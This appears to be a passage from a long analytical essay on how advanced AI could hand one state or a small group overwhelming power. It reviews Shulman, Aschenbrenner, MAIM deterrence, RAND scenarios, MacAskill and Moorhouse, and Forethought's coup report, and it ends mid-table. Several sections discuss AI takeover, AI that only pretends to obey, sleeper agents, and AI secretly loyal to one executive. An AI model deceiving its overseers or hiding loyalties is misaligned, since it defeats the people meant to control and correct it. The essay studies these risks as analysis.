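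He thought it more likely than not that the economic transformation would begin within twenty years. That estimate didn't cover one country using it to disarm the others, which he hoped states would prevent. He thought each bloc would probably dislike being helpless more than it would enjoy having helpless rivals, so he saw plenty of room for a deal if states negotiated it before anyone saw a chance of supremacy and scrambled for it. He named two possible holders of global dominance, rogue AI and a single political bloc. He considered AI takeover a serious risk, but not his median outcome.

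### Aschenbrenner's version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, the same month as Shulman's second interview. The essay and the interview share many examples, including mouse-sized drones, and it isn't clear who influenced whom, though Shulman had already used at least two of the examples, Iraq and the hidden submarines, in his 2023 interview. Aschenbrenner's essay was much more of a call to action. He wrote that the United States "must win" the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than the smartest people.

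He first argued that a country with superintelligence would have billions of automated scientists and engineers who could develop weapons day and night. He asked readers to imagine the military history of the twentieth century squeezed into less than ten years. An army would go from horses and trenches to tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years after that, and then to stealth aircraft and precision bombing. Robot factories would also produce weapons in huge numbers, including "millions of missile interceptors; billions of drones".

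Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead is worth. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, which would normally force an attacker to bring three to five times as many troops. The American-led coalition had roughly equal numbers at best, but it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributed the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, which consisted of fairly ordinary things such as guided bombs, better tank sights and early stealth aircraft.

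His figures imply between about 70 and 170 Iraqi deaths for each coalition death. That fits the ratio of about 100 to 1 that Shulman gave Patel for fighting in the two Iraq wars, but not the "hundreds or 1,000 to 1" that he gave in 2024 for the first war. Technology also explains only part of the result, because the coalition's troops were much better trained and more than five weeks of bombing came before the hundred hours of ground fighting.

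Aschenbrenner claimed that a lead of "a year or two or three" on superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq in the Gulf War. His illustration of a century of progress in ten years roughly supports this. At that rate, a lead of two to three years would equal the coalition's, but a one-year lead would be enough only if weapons improved at least twice as fast. He also thought that a lead of mere months might be enough. For six months to equal even twenty years, progress would have to be forty times as fast as in the twentieth century, well beyond the tenfold rate in his illustration. His reason for the shorter figure was different. He thought that during a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months might separate AI of about human ability from far better AI, which might shut down an older military by hacking alone.

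Aschenbrenner's growth figures were much lower than Shulman's. Wiblin introduced Shulman as someone who thought the world economy could come to double in well under a year. Aschenbrenner called it plausible that growth would reach "the 10s of percent a year", and wrote that within a decade at most the leaders' economies would "trounce" everyone else's. That depends on where in that range growth falls. If the leader grows at 30% a year and a rival at 3%, the ratio of the leader's economy to the rival's increases about tenfold over a decade. If the leader grows at 10% a year instead, the ratio only about doubles.

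Aschenbrenner was more confident in some of these claims than in others. He wrote that it "seems clear" that militaries without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed within years, and added that this would not require godlike inventions. He thought it likely that the leader could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they were used, but only plausible that a few months' lead would be enough. He also granted that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow things down.

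He wanted the United States and its allies to have a lead of about two years, partly because of the danger of losing control of the AI itself. A two-year lead would let a country spend six months making its systems safe, while a two-month lead would force it to rush. Once it was clear that America would win, it could offer China and others a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs if they accepted limits on dangerous technology. The United States would use its power to enforce the rules. Bostrom would probably call this a singleton, though a fairly restrained one.

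Aschenbrenner was far more worried about a dictator in the same position. He argued that robot soldiers and police would obey one person perfectly and AI could check every citizen for disloyalty, removing nearly every threat that has brought down dictators. He was writing mostly about the Chinese Communist Party, but the argument applies to any government whose army no longer depends on human soldiers. Shulman discussed how hard it would be to prevent coups in such a country in the second part of his 2024 interview with Wiblin.

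### From designs to weapons

A superintelligent research programme would at first have only designs for better weapons, whereas the coalition in the Gulf War already had its better weapons on the battlefield. In the first half of his 2023 conversation with Patel, Shulman had already described a similar delay in the AI industry. A better program improves every chip that can run it, while a better chip design takes months to produce and does nothing for existing chips. If weapons follow the same pattern, the first military gains would come from hacking, reading sensor data and better guidance for existing missiles. Swarms of new drones and interceptors would not be available until factories could produce them.

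Shulman cited the Second World War as a precedent for building those factories, since American industry converted to military production over several years without superhuman AI to manage the work. He estimated that the world's car industry, which makes over 60 million vehicles a year, handles enough material to make a billion human-sized robots a year. He expected those robots to then build more robots, doubling their number in less than a year.

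The time needed to build weapons is a weaker objection to this argument than people often think, because it delays the rival too. If the leader and a rival two years behind each take three years to field a new weapon, the leader has it to itself from the third year to the fifth. If each took six years, the leader would still have it to itself for two years, from the sixth to the eighth.

The delay does give the rival time to respond, by stealing the design, building more missiles or attacking first. Aschenbrenner's own account implies that a two-year lead would be hard to keep. He was very worried about theft, because he thought security at American AI labs was so poor that China could easily infiltrate them. With a stolen copy of an automated AI researcher, he thought, China could start its own intelligence explosion. His figures also suggested that China could get enough chips and electricity.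 In 2024 he estimated that China's best domestically made AI chips cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, which he thought its government could afford. He also noted that in a decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would hold

Unlike Iraq, Russia and China have nuclear weapons, so a country that wanted to dominate either of them would need a nearly perfect way to prevent nuclear retaliation.

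Aschenbrenner mentioned Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, 99% of which Israel and its allies reportedly shot down. The remaining 1% is three missiles, which could destroy three cities if they carried nuclear warheads. If a rival has 200 warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of stopping each one independently, the chance of stopping all 200 is only about 13%. At 99.9% each, it rises to about 82%, which still leaves nearly a one-in-five chance of losing at least one city.

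Shulman and Aschenbrenner thought the odds could get that good or better because the attacker would have several chances to stop each warhead. It could sabotage the missile on the ground or sink the submarine carrying it, then shoot at whatever was launched. If each of three separate defences stops nine warheads in ten, only one in a thousand gets through. Thousands of interceptors per missile should stop far more than nine in ten.

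The argument is weak because it assumes the defences are separate. One wrong belief about where the submarines are, or about how a warhead behaves in flight, could make them all fail together. The attacker could never rehearse against the rival's real forces, and the rival would have time to react, perhaps by building more warheads or preparing to launch at the first sign of attack. A leading state might well be able to disarm its rivals but never be sure enough of this to try. Aschenbrenner himself expected new weapons and defences to upset the nuclear balance "repeatedly", which is hard to reconcile with any one of them deciding it permanently.

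### Sabotage before the race is over

A rival that expects to become helpless has its best chance to act before that happens. Aschenbrenner recognized this in a footnote, writing that countries would have a big incentive to disable one another's superintelligence computing clusters before anyone gained a permanent lead. He thought there was a real chance of a world war, and he took this danger as another reason for the United States to get well ahead.

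In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) based a theory of deterrence on the same incentive. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They accepted much of the military argument, writing that if only one country had superintelligence, its rivals might be as badly outmatched as the Aztecs were by the Spanish.

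They also distinguished two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries without disabling their nuclear deterrent, perhaps with a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's critical infrastructure all at once. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also disable the deterrent, for example by making the oceans transparent enough to reveal every submarine, and could then decide its rivals' fate. The difficulties of carrying out a perfect disarming strike make a strategic monopoly less plausible, but they barely weaken the case for subnuclear dominance.

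Hendrycks and his co-authors predicted that rivals would not let a project get that far. A state racing for superintelligence would endanger everyone if it lost control of its AI, and every other state if it kept control, so its rivals would have reason to stop the project either way. They could quietly degrade the AI's training, or they could bomb the data centre. Governments would foresee this, so none would dare to make an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They believed that it already described the position of the leading AI powers, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

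They called the arrangement "potentially stable" and said that, to keep it stable, states should spell out in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let other states see some of what happens inside those centres.

MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A nuclear power retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM a government has to act on a guess about what a rival's project will become. A dangerous training run may use the same buildings and chips as a commercial one. MAIM can't work without setting escalation thresholds and watching rival projects, both of which Hendrycks and his co-authors classed as "wicked problems", meaning problems with no clear test of success.

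Fast AI progress would make both arms control and sabotage harder. Aschenbrenner thought that arms control would fail around the arrival of superintelligence because a state that cheated could gain a decisive lead within months by racing in secret. To sabotage the project, a rival would have to notice it, agree on what it meant and act within those months. The project might also be hard to notice. If better software alone can drive much of an intelligence explosion, as Shulman thought possible, the project could run on chips that its owners had installed long before.

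A government may also doubt that its rival would attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives two precedents for preventive action. Bertrand Russell proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, and the Soviet Union and China both acquired nuclear weapons. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq, unlike the United States and China today, could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Secret sabotage carries less risk of war but is less effective, because a country can repair its computers and restart from a saved copy of its AI, so the saboteur might have to succeed every few months for years.

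A state that feels vulnerable may protect its data centres rather than live with the threat of sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by the American research organisation RAND, advised the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. They thought the belief in an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage was dangerous because it drives states into an all-out race. Their advice conflicts with MAIM, which works only while AI projects remain easy to sabotage. But if sabotage is as easy as Hendrycks and his co-authors believed, a state could spend a great deal on protection and still be exposed.

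### Whether cheap weapons help the weak

All these writers assumed that whoever had the best AI would gain the most from it. Paul Scharre, an analyst of military AI, argued in June 2026 that cheap drones and AI instead help weaker powers. Patel had raised an older form of this objection with Shulman in 2023, pointing out that the Taliban fought the United States with decades-old rifles, suffered more deaths and still won, as the Vietcong had before them.

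Shulman replied that in both wars American technology had been good enough to destroy any fixed position. But within the legal and moral limits they accepted, the Americans couldn't stop people from fighting them village by village. He thought AI would be very good at stopping this kind of resistance. Billions of smartphones already have cameras and microphones, and cheap AI could watch and listen through all of them, so a ruler willing to do this could catch a rebellion as it began. This reply is strong if the occupier is ruthless, but one that accepted the same limits as the Americans would still face many of the same problems.

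Besides waging an insurgency, a weak country can resist a strong one by threatening to do terrible damage. Aschenbrenner noted that destruction has become cheaper throughout the history of technology. He expected superintelligence to continue the trend, so that terrorists might afford new biological weapons and North Korea might use them to coerce other countries. He offered this as a reason for America to lead and to control the spread of AI. But a country that can threaten millions of deaths with a laboratory has a deterrent that hunting submarines will not remove.

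Shulman had made nearly the same point about rogue AI. He told Patel that biological weapons need less equipment than any other weapon of mass destruction, and that an AI that could kill most of humanity with them would deal with the superpowers as an equal. A lagging state with good enough AI could be in that position too. The leading state might vaccinate its own people, as Shulman imagined an AI doing for those who surrendered to it, but the state would have to prepare for pathogens it had never seen.

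Cheap weapons are therefore a stronger argument against complete domination than against a large military lead. A weak country with drones and a germ laboratory may be able to make conquest too damaging to attempt, even if it can't project power itself. Drones also do less to offset the stronger side's advantage once that side can build a thousand for each one it faces. Specialists were still debating whether AGI would transform the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power within reach of more people when Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* collected papers on the question in September 2025. The contributors did agree that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI.

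### RAND's eight scenarios

Pavel, Ke and colleagues at RAND turned this kind of disagreement into a set of possible futures in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025). They reviewed earlier writing and interviewed 26 people, including AI researchers and former policymakers. Their scenarios differ in whether a single actor leads the development of AGI or several race closely, and in who gains from it: the United States, its adversaries, neither, or nobody because development stops.

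| Scenario | Who develops AGI | Result | One dominant state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several | The United States gains, together with its allies | No, a coalition under American leadership |
| Cold War 2 | Several | Adversaries gain; China draws level with the United States | No |
| The Wild Frontier | Many states, firms and private groups | The United States and its adversaries both lose power | No |
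| The Corked Bottle | Several | An accident leads to a treaty that restricts development | No |
| The New '90s | One | The United States gains | Yes, the United States |
| Authoritarian Advantage | One | China gains | Yes, China |
| The AGI Coup | One | The United States and its adversaries both lose power | No |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | One | War halts development | No |

Two of the eight scenarios end with one dominant state, and both require a single actor to lead from the start. Pavel and his colleagues chose the scenarios for the size of their effects, not their likelihood, and said they weren't predictions, so two in eight isn't an estimate of the odds that one state will dominate.

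In The New '90s, American companies build AGI in close partnership with the government, which takes direct control because AI turns out to be better at finding security holes than at fixing them. Other countries are more than a year behind in building AGI and several years behind in using it. The result resembles the period after the Cold War. Russia still had thousands of nuclear warheads in the 1990s, so Hendrycks and his co-authors would probably call this subnuclear dominance. Pavel and his colleagues admitted that history offers weaker parallels for this scenario than for their others.

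In Authoritarian Advantage, China starts to win without a war. AGI turns out to suit centralized governments, and China spreads its influence by selling surveillance systems and sharing computing power, while its robots take over low-skilled work. The United States struggles with unemployment, disinformation and unrest. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, describes drones hunting for missile launchers. China's victory in Authoritarian Advantage depends at least as much on American weakness at home as on Chinese technology.

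The Wild Frontier describes a future in which AGI is cheap. Export controls fail, and thieves or developers spread the models until corporations, criminals and political radicals all have systems about as good as any government's. States exhaust themselves dealing with these groups. Pavel and his colleagues compared this to hacking, which many groups can already do, and to American fears in the 1960s that dozens of countries would soon have nuclear weapons. Those fears proved exaggerated, partly because bombs stayed hard to build. A stolen AI model is much easier to copy than a bomb, although running millions of copies still takes many chips.

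The scenarios that favour America also assume that being first with AGI, or controlling the supply of chips, would bring a lasting advantage. Pavel and his colleagues made this assumption in their discussion of the democratic coalition, but they conceded that a "fast follower" might get most of the benefit by copying the leader a little later. They said it was unclear which of these was true.

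## March 2025: "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" and the wider list of dangers

The case for military dominance assumes that AI will greatly speed up technology. Aschenbrenner asked readers to imagine a century of military progress in under ten years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) tried to calculate whether progress that fast was likely. Will MacAskill is an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He and Fin Moorhouse wrote the essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI.

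"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" concluded that once AI could replace human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress within a decade was "more likely than not", unless the world agreed to slow down. It then covered what could go wrong in that decade besides AI takeover.

### The calculation

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, doubling roughly every 18 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse measured AI research effort by the number of human researchers who would contribute as much. In early 2025, the computing power available for running AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and better software let the same computing power do about ten times as much work as the year before. Together these trends multiplied AI research effort by 25 each year, so it doubled about every two and a half months. They called this 600 times faster than human growth based on annual percentages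 (2,400% against 4%), but it is about 80 times faster when measured by doubling time.

This growth has little effect on the overall pace of research while AI does only a small share of the work. It largely determines that pace once AI contributes as much as all human researchers combined. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" calls this point parity, considers it likely within two decades, and makes two projections for the ten years after it.

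| Yearly growth after parity | Slower scenario | Faster scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training AI | None | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Computing power for running AI | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| AI research effort over the decade | About 10 million-fold | About 100 trillion-fold |

In the slower scenario, electricity shortages have stopped training runs from growing, and AI doesn't set off a self-sustaining cycle of improvements to its own software. The faster scenario includes such a cycle, which "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" gives a roughly even chance. The paper's main claim therefore doesn't depend on the runaway self-improvement central to Yudkowsky's forecast.

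More research effort brings diminishing returns, so they used a standard equation from growth economics. If A is the level of technology, S is total research effort and α is a constant, technology grows at the rate

(dA/dt)/A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" sets λ at 0.75 because researchers duplicate one another's work. With that value, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about thirty times as fast. The paper sets β at 2.4 because new ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

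If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology eventually grows by 1.25% a year (0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4). For technology to grow ten times as fast, research effort must first jump about 21-fold and then grow by 40% a year for ten years, which multiplies it by another 29. The total increase is about 600-fold. In the slower scenario, research effort increases ten-million-fold, which by the paper's calculation is enough for more than 300 years of ordinary progress in a decade.

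### Objections to the estimate

Research also takes equipment, laboratories and people to work in them. Rob Wiblin raised this with MacAskill in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded the month before the essay came out, saying that some people think progress comes mostly from physical work such as pipetting. MacAskill replied that human labour accounts for about 80% of research and equipment for only 20%.

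The essay uses a more cautious 70%. If the other 30% doesn't grow at all, the necessary increase in thinking rises from about 600-fold to about 7,000-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse allowed for 10,000-fold, and their slower scenario still exceeds that by a factor of a thousand. (One passage of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the slower projection as ten billion-fold, but the table there gives ten million.)

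In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse reported a harder version of the objection, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell. Some experiments have to happen one after another, and extra researchers can't make a drug trial finish sooner. If the growth rate of technology rises only with the logarithm of research effort, a ten-million-fold increase in effort raises growth about 13-fold, from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. They conceded that "the case no longer seems clear" on this assumption, especially since the simplified model ignores that ideas get harder to find.

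The problem is larger than the paper's figures imply, because technology reaches 19.6% growth only at the end of the decade. If effort rises fivefold each year, growth averages about 10.5%, which gives about seventy years of progress in ten. That would still be an enormous change, but the claim of a full century depends on how much research has to happen in sequence.

They also argued that slow progress in some fields needn't prevent rapid progress overall. Even if medicine stood still, the world might get a century's worth of progress from mathematics, computer science and subjects that rely on simulation. This argument supports their estimate of progress more than it supports the case that power would become concentrated. MacAskill told Wiblin that he didn't know how much knowing all of mathematics would change the world, and that it might matter less than the atomic bomb did. A century's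 worth of progress made up mainly of theorems would meet their definition without giving anyone a new weapon. But they expected physical technology to speed up too, because researchers with almost unlimited thinking time could design far better experiments and learn more from old data.

MacAskill took two other doubts more seriously. AI that can do everything a human scientist does might be a long way off, and people might not let technology move this fast. Countries have held back from cloning humans, and China jailed the scientist He Jiankui after he produced genetically edited twins. MacAskill thought similar caution could delay the speed-up, but would be hard to maintain once many countries could build factories that copied themselves. He also volunteered that superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, did not share many of his views.

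### The grand challenges

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" argues that faster technological progress is dangerous because people and institutions don't speed up with it. If the century after 1925 had been compressed into ten years, three months would have separated the start of the Manhattan Project from the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

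MacAskill and Moorhouse called the most important problems of such a decade "grand challenges". A development qualifies if decisions about it change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, on a scale that runs from immediate, painless extinction to a civilisation in which everyone is morally perfect and cooperates. This threshold is low enough that a technology that let a dictatorship hold 1% of all resources forever would qualify, so readers can infer little about the size of a danger from its inclusion on the list.

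"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" lists AI takeover first, followed by new weapons, concentration of power, technologies that lock in one group's values, the treatment of AI systems that may be conscious, the ownership of space, competition that rewards recklessness, and damage to public reasoning. The last two items are the risk of wasting the coming abundance and problems that nobody has yet imagined.

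"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" devoted only a few paragraphs to AI takeover, because others had already covered it well. It said there were reasonable arguments that takeover would happen by default without a concerted effort to prevent it, and that the risk was more neglected than it should be. It gave no probability of its own, but cited a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which just over half gave at least a 10% chance that humans would fail to control advanced AI and would die out or permanently lose power as a result.

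In the interview, MacAskill put existential risk from AI at 1% to 10%, which he called optimistic compared with others who worry about it. He gave no figure for human takeover, but said it was "in the same ballpark of importance" as AI takeover. People in his field usually judge a problem's importance by how bad it would be as well as how likely it is, so his comparison is not an estimate of 1% to 10% for human takeover.

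### How power could concentrate

MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that, in the extreme case, one country, one company or even one person could hold almost all the power in the world. Like Aschenbrenner, they thought obedient AI would protect a dictator from desertion and revolt. People who don't yet rule a country might seize it by taking control of its automated army or building their own.

Business owners and landowners could gain without using force. If machines did most of the work, most income would go to those who owned the machines and the land. Ownership is already more unequal than income, and people who owned little could no longer catch up by working hard.

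Differences between countries could widen too. If the American economy had grown by 1.5% a year from 1950 to 2020 instead of about 3%, it would have ended up roughly the size of Germany's. When growth accelerates, a country can extend its lead even over rivals on the same growth path. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrated this with two economies that follow E = e^(t²), with the leader one unit of time ahead. The leader's economy is then e^(2t+1) times the size of the follower's, which is about 20 times at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2. Under steady exponential growth, the ratio would stay constant.

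MacAskill acknowledged that such a lead would normally be temporary, because the leader's technological progress would eventually slow and others would catch up. But the leader could make its lead permanent by using it to claim resources that nobody owned yet. It might buy the best sites for power stations, cover parts of the high seas with solar farms, and then build in space. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's energy, so a country that captured much of the rest could dwarf all the others without attacking anyone or making anyone poorer.

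Wiblin asked why rivals would let this happen. MacAskill thought the law might help prevent it. If a treaty clearly treated the seizure of space resources as theft, a threat to stop it by force would be more believable, and voters in a democracy might oppose breaking the treaty. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty is vague about private ownership. But a treaty helps only while the other countries together are still strong enough to enforce it.

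### Why it might be permanent

Past regimes have changed partly because rulers die and their successors believe different things. AI could remove that source of change. A government could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies, so that loyalty never drifted. AI could also preserve a founder's wishes after the founder's death, which MacAskill compared to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever Americans disagreed about what the Constitution meant.

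Foreign competition is another source of change, because people can see when life is better elsewhere. That competition would disappear if one country dominated the rest, as Bostrom pointed out in 2005. MacAskill found it "quite plausible" that a single country would end up with most of the world economy and become a world government in practice. He and Moorhouse also thought the major powers might agree to create a world government to manage the upheaval, and that its constitution could last just as long.

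All of this assumes that the ruler's AI actually obeys, and keeps obeying for centuries. If it only pretends to, the ruler has handed the country to the AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse give no probability for that happening, for any of the routes to power, or for the result being permanent.

### What superintelligence could fix later

Many people who expected superintelligence thought everything depended on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its designers intend. They thought that if alignment failed, humanity would lose control and nothing else would matter, while an aligned superintelligence could solve the remaining problems.

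MacAskill and Moorhouse agreed with part of this. There is little point in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far better, and most work on nanotechnology can also wait. But people have to prepare early if a problem will arrive before AI can help with it, or if the chance to solve it will disappear before then, and human takeover meets both conditions.

A takeover by people using AI could come early because the people most able to seize power already have some. MacAskill treated the ability to take over as the product of intelligence and existing power. A president or the head of a large company needs less help from AI than an AI would need if it started with no power and had people watching it. If such a person succeeded, the new ruler would control any later superintelligence, so it could not undo the takeover.

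The chance to prevent a takeover may also disappear early. While nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence, the United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one has won, it has no reason to share. Similarly, nearly all Americans today might support rules to stop a small group from seizing the government, but people who came to expect to be in that group would start to resist those rules.

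The bargain between countries is the weaker half of this argument. It appeals to a government that thinks it has a modest chance of winning, but a government confident of victory would probably refuse. The loser also needs a way to hold the winner to its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admitted this would be very hard to arrange, although they hoped AI might help. The argument about timing is stronger, because it requires only that AI becomes useful to powerful people before it can take over by itself.

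Someone who is almost certain that alignment will fail has little reason to work on the other dangers, but someone less certain does. Suppose one person puts the chance of AI takeover at 60% and another puts it at 1%. The first thinks humans have a 40% chance of staying in control and the second thinks they have a 99% chance, so the first should care about two-fifths as much as the second about problems that arise only if humans stay in control. MacAskill said he knew people who put the risk of catastrophe from AI takeover at 70% and still supported his agenda. But a pessimist who thinks the only solution is not to build superintelligence would disagree, since not building it would also prevent most of the other dangers.

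### MacAskill's change of mind

MacAskill had once argued publicly against the idea that the present is an unusually important time in history. He reasoned that any particular period was unlikely to be the decisive one, and that technology had advanced at a steady pace for a century. He told 80,000 Hours that since 2017 he had been informally comparing this kind of reasoning with forecasts by people who studied how a particular trend worked, and that those forecasts had done better on the spread of COVID, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI. He wished he had kept a formal record, and without one it is hard to tell whether he mostly remembered the successes. By early 2025 he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years.

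He had therefore changed his mind about how soon and how fast AI would transform the world. He didn't say that he had once expected a single AI to take over and now expected a human to do it. He said he chose his new subject because other people had already discussed AI takeover at length, the other dangers had received less attention, and a background in philosophy was useful for such messy questions. In 2012 and 2013 he had attended seminars on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and thought the book would have little effect. It turned out to be influential, and he hoped early work on the neglected dangers might matter as much.

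The essay is therefore better evidence of a new research agenda than of a new belief about who would end up in charge. Bostrom and Shulman had described people ruling with overwhelmingly powerful AI years earlier, but MacAskill and Moorhouse gave other researchers a reason to work on the problem immediately. Tom Davidson, MacAskill's colleague at Forethought, was already working on it. Wiblin spent only a few minutes of the interview on seizures of power by small groups because he had planned a whole episode on them with Davidson.

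## April 2025: the analysis of AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, appeared a month after MacAskill and Moorhouse's essay. It explains how a small group, or even one person, might use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group that relies on AI in place of human supporters. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar asked who would control the leading state, whereas Shulman and Aschenbrenner had mostly considered what that state could do to other states.

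### Why rulers have needed other people

A dictator needs people to collect taxes, run ministries and carry weapons, and those people can refuse. Aschenbrenner and MacAskill had noted that obedient AI could remove this check. A new ruler could later replace even the allies who had helped in the coup with AI.

The argument depends on AI replacing people completely, because a leader still needs soldiers and officials if AI only helps them do their jobs. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the Industrial Revolution had helped democracy by making an educated, free population an economic advantage. He thought AI could reverse that.

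There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but very few in mature democracies. In an August 2025 AXRP interview with Daniel Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explained why, drawing on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. In Singh's theory, soldiers want to avoid fighting one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters try to create that expectation by capturing a radio station and announcing victory, or by gathering the generals, declaring that everyone present supports the coup, and waiting for objections. A tenth of an army can win this way even if the rest would prefer the old government. American soldiers expect one another to defend the Constitution, so a plotter can hardly propose a coup to them.

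That expectation might be absent from an automated army. Davidson thought a tenth of the army's weapons would be enough for a coup if they obeyed the plotter and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

Holding on to power after a coup is harder than seizing it, and requires much more automation. Davidson mentioned a coup in Ghana after which discontent spread so widely that the army handed power back. He expected similar uproar if a country had automated only its army. But robots would fire on protesters when human soldiers might not, and once machines could also do most civilian work, the new ruler could ignore a general strike.

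### The workforce estimate

The AI in these scenarios is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. To show how much work it could do, Forethought's report estimates the workforce that one AI company could run by 2030:

1 to 10 billion copies × 5 times human working hours = 5 to 50 billion workers

The factor of five comes from working hours, since an AI can work all 8,760 hours in a year and the average American works about 1,800. The number of copies is much less certain, because it depends on the assumption that AI will need no more computing than a human brain does for the same work. Davidson and his co-authors used estimates of the brain's computing power that run from 10^13 to 10^17 calculations a second, so a footnote gives a much wider range for the workforce, from 5 million to 50 billion.

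Both ends of that range imply that the company can perform about 10^23 calculations a second. It can therefore run a billion copies only if each needs no more than 10^14, the figure Karnofsky used in 2022. If each needs 10^15, the middle of the range, the company can run 100 million copies, which do the work of about 500 million people.

About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide. An AI workforce of 500 million would outnumber them 25 to one, which supports the claim that a single company could do far more research than the rest of the world. An AI workforce of 5 million would be only a quarter the size of the human one and would have to make up the difference by being more skilled. The report also allows for fewer copies that each think faster. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person and works without stopping does 30 eight-hour days of work in 24 hours.

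All of this describes what a company could afford to run if such AI existed by 2030. Davidson and his co-authors called it plausible that AI would surpass human experts within five or ten years, but didn't give a probability.

### Three ways AI could make a coup easier

*AI loyal to one leader.* A head of state could openly ask for an obedient robot army. The request would sound reasonable because the head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and because human operators, not their weapons, have always judged whether an order is legal. If machines replace the operators and aren't designed to make that judgment, the head of state may be the only person left to make it. Davidson told Filan that the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit a president's control of the military, but that he couldn't be confident its text rules out a robot army loyal to the president.

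This could also happen through haste. In one of the report's scenarios, a country under threat from a rival buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which takes priority. Even careful designers would find it hard to say what a robot should do when a president and a court disagree about what is legal.

*Hidden loyalties.* An AI could appear to serve the public while secretly working for one person. Davidson and his co-authors worried most about the heads of AI companies creating such systems. Once AI does a company's research, its chief executive needs no human accomplices, and few employees may be left to notice anything wrong. Each generation of AI also helps build the next, so a hidden loyalty could spread to systems that the army buys years later.

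Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", AI models that behave normally until particular circumstances arise. Davidson considered the existing ones far too crude to be dangerous. But he argued that hidden loyalties were more technically plausible than the accidental scheming that many AI safety researchers fear, because if training can give an AI a secret goal that nobody intended, a skilled team should be able to give it one on purpose. This is a good argument that hidden loyalties are feasible, though it leaves open whether anyone would try to create them.

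*Exclusive access to the strongest AI.* A few executives or officials might have far better AI than everyone else. Davidson gave several reasons to expect this in a July 2025 interview with Gus Docker of the Future of Life Institute, which The Cognitive Revolution rebroadcast as *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. Spending on AI development was roughly tripling every year, and the world made less than a trillion dollars' worth of computer chips a year, so there might be enough chips for only one trillion-dollar project. The first company to automate its research could turn a three-month lead into a very large one. A government might also merge the country's AI projects into one.

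A leader with this kind of access could divert 1% of the project's computing power to planning a coup, which Davidson compared to having a million brilliant people plot around the clock. But the AIs might not be very good at plotting at first. Davidson told Filan that training gives AI plenty of feedback on coding and mathematics but very little on how a political plan works out in a complicated society, so he expected skill at strategy to come later.

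These dangers also make one another worse. A president with exclusive access to the best AI can ask it how to get a loyal army past Congress. A chief executive with the same access can create hidden loyalties that nobody outside the company has the skill to find. If the company's AI workforce obeys only its chief executive, no employee can report those loyalties. And if every advanced AI has the same hidden loyalty, outsiders who use one to inspect the others can't trust its findings.

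### Routes to a coup, and who might take them

| Route | What happens | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient army | A head of state or commander orders robots to seize power | Autonomous weapons that follow one person's orders even when they are illegal |
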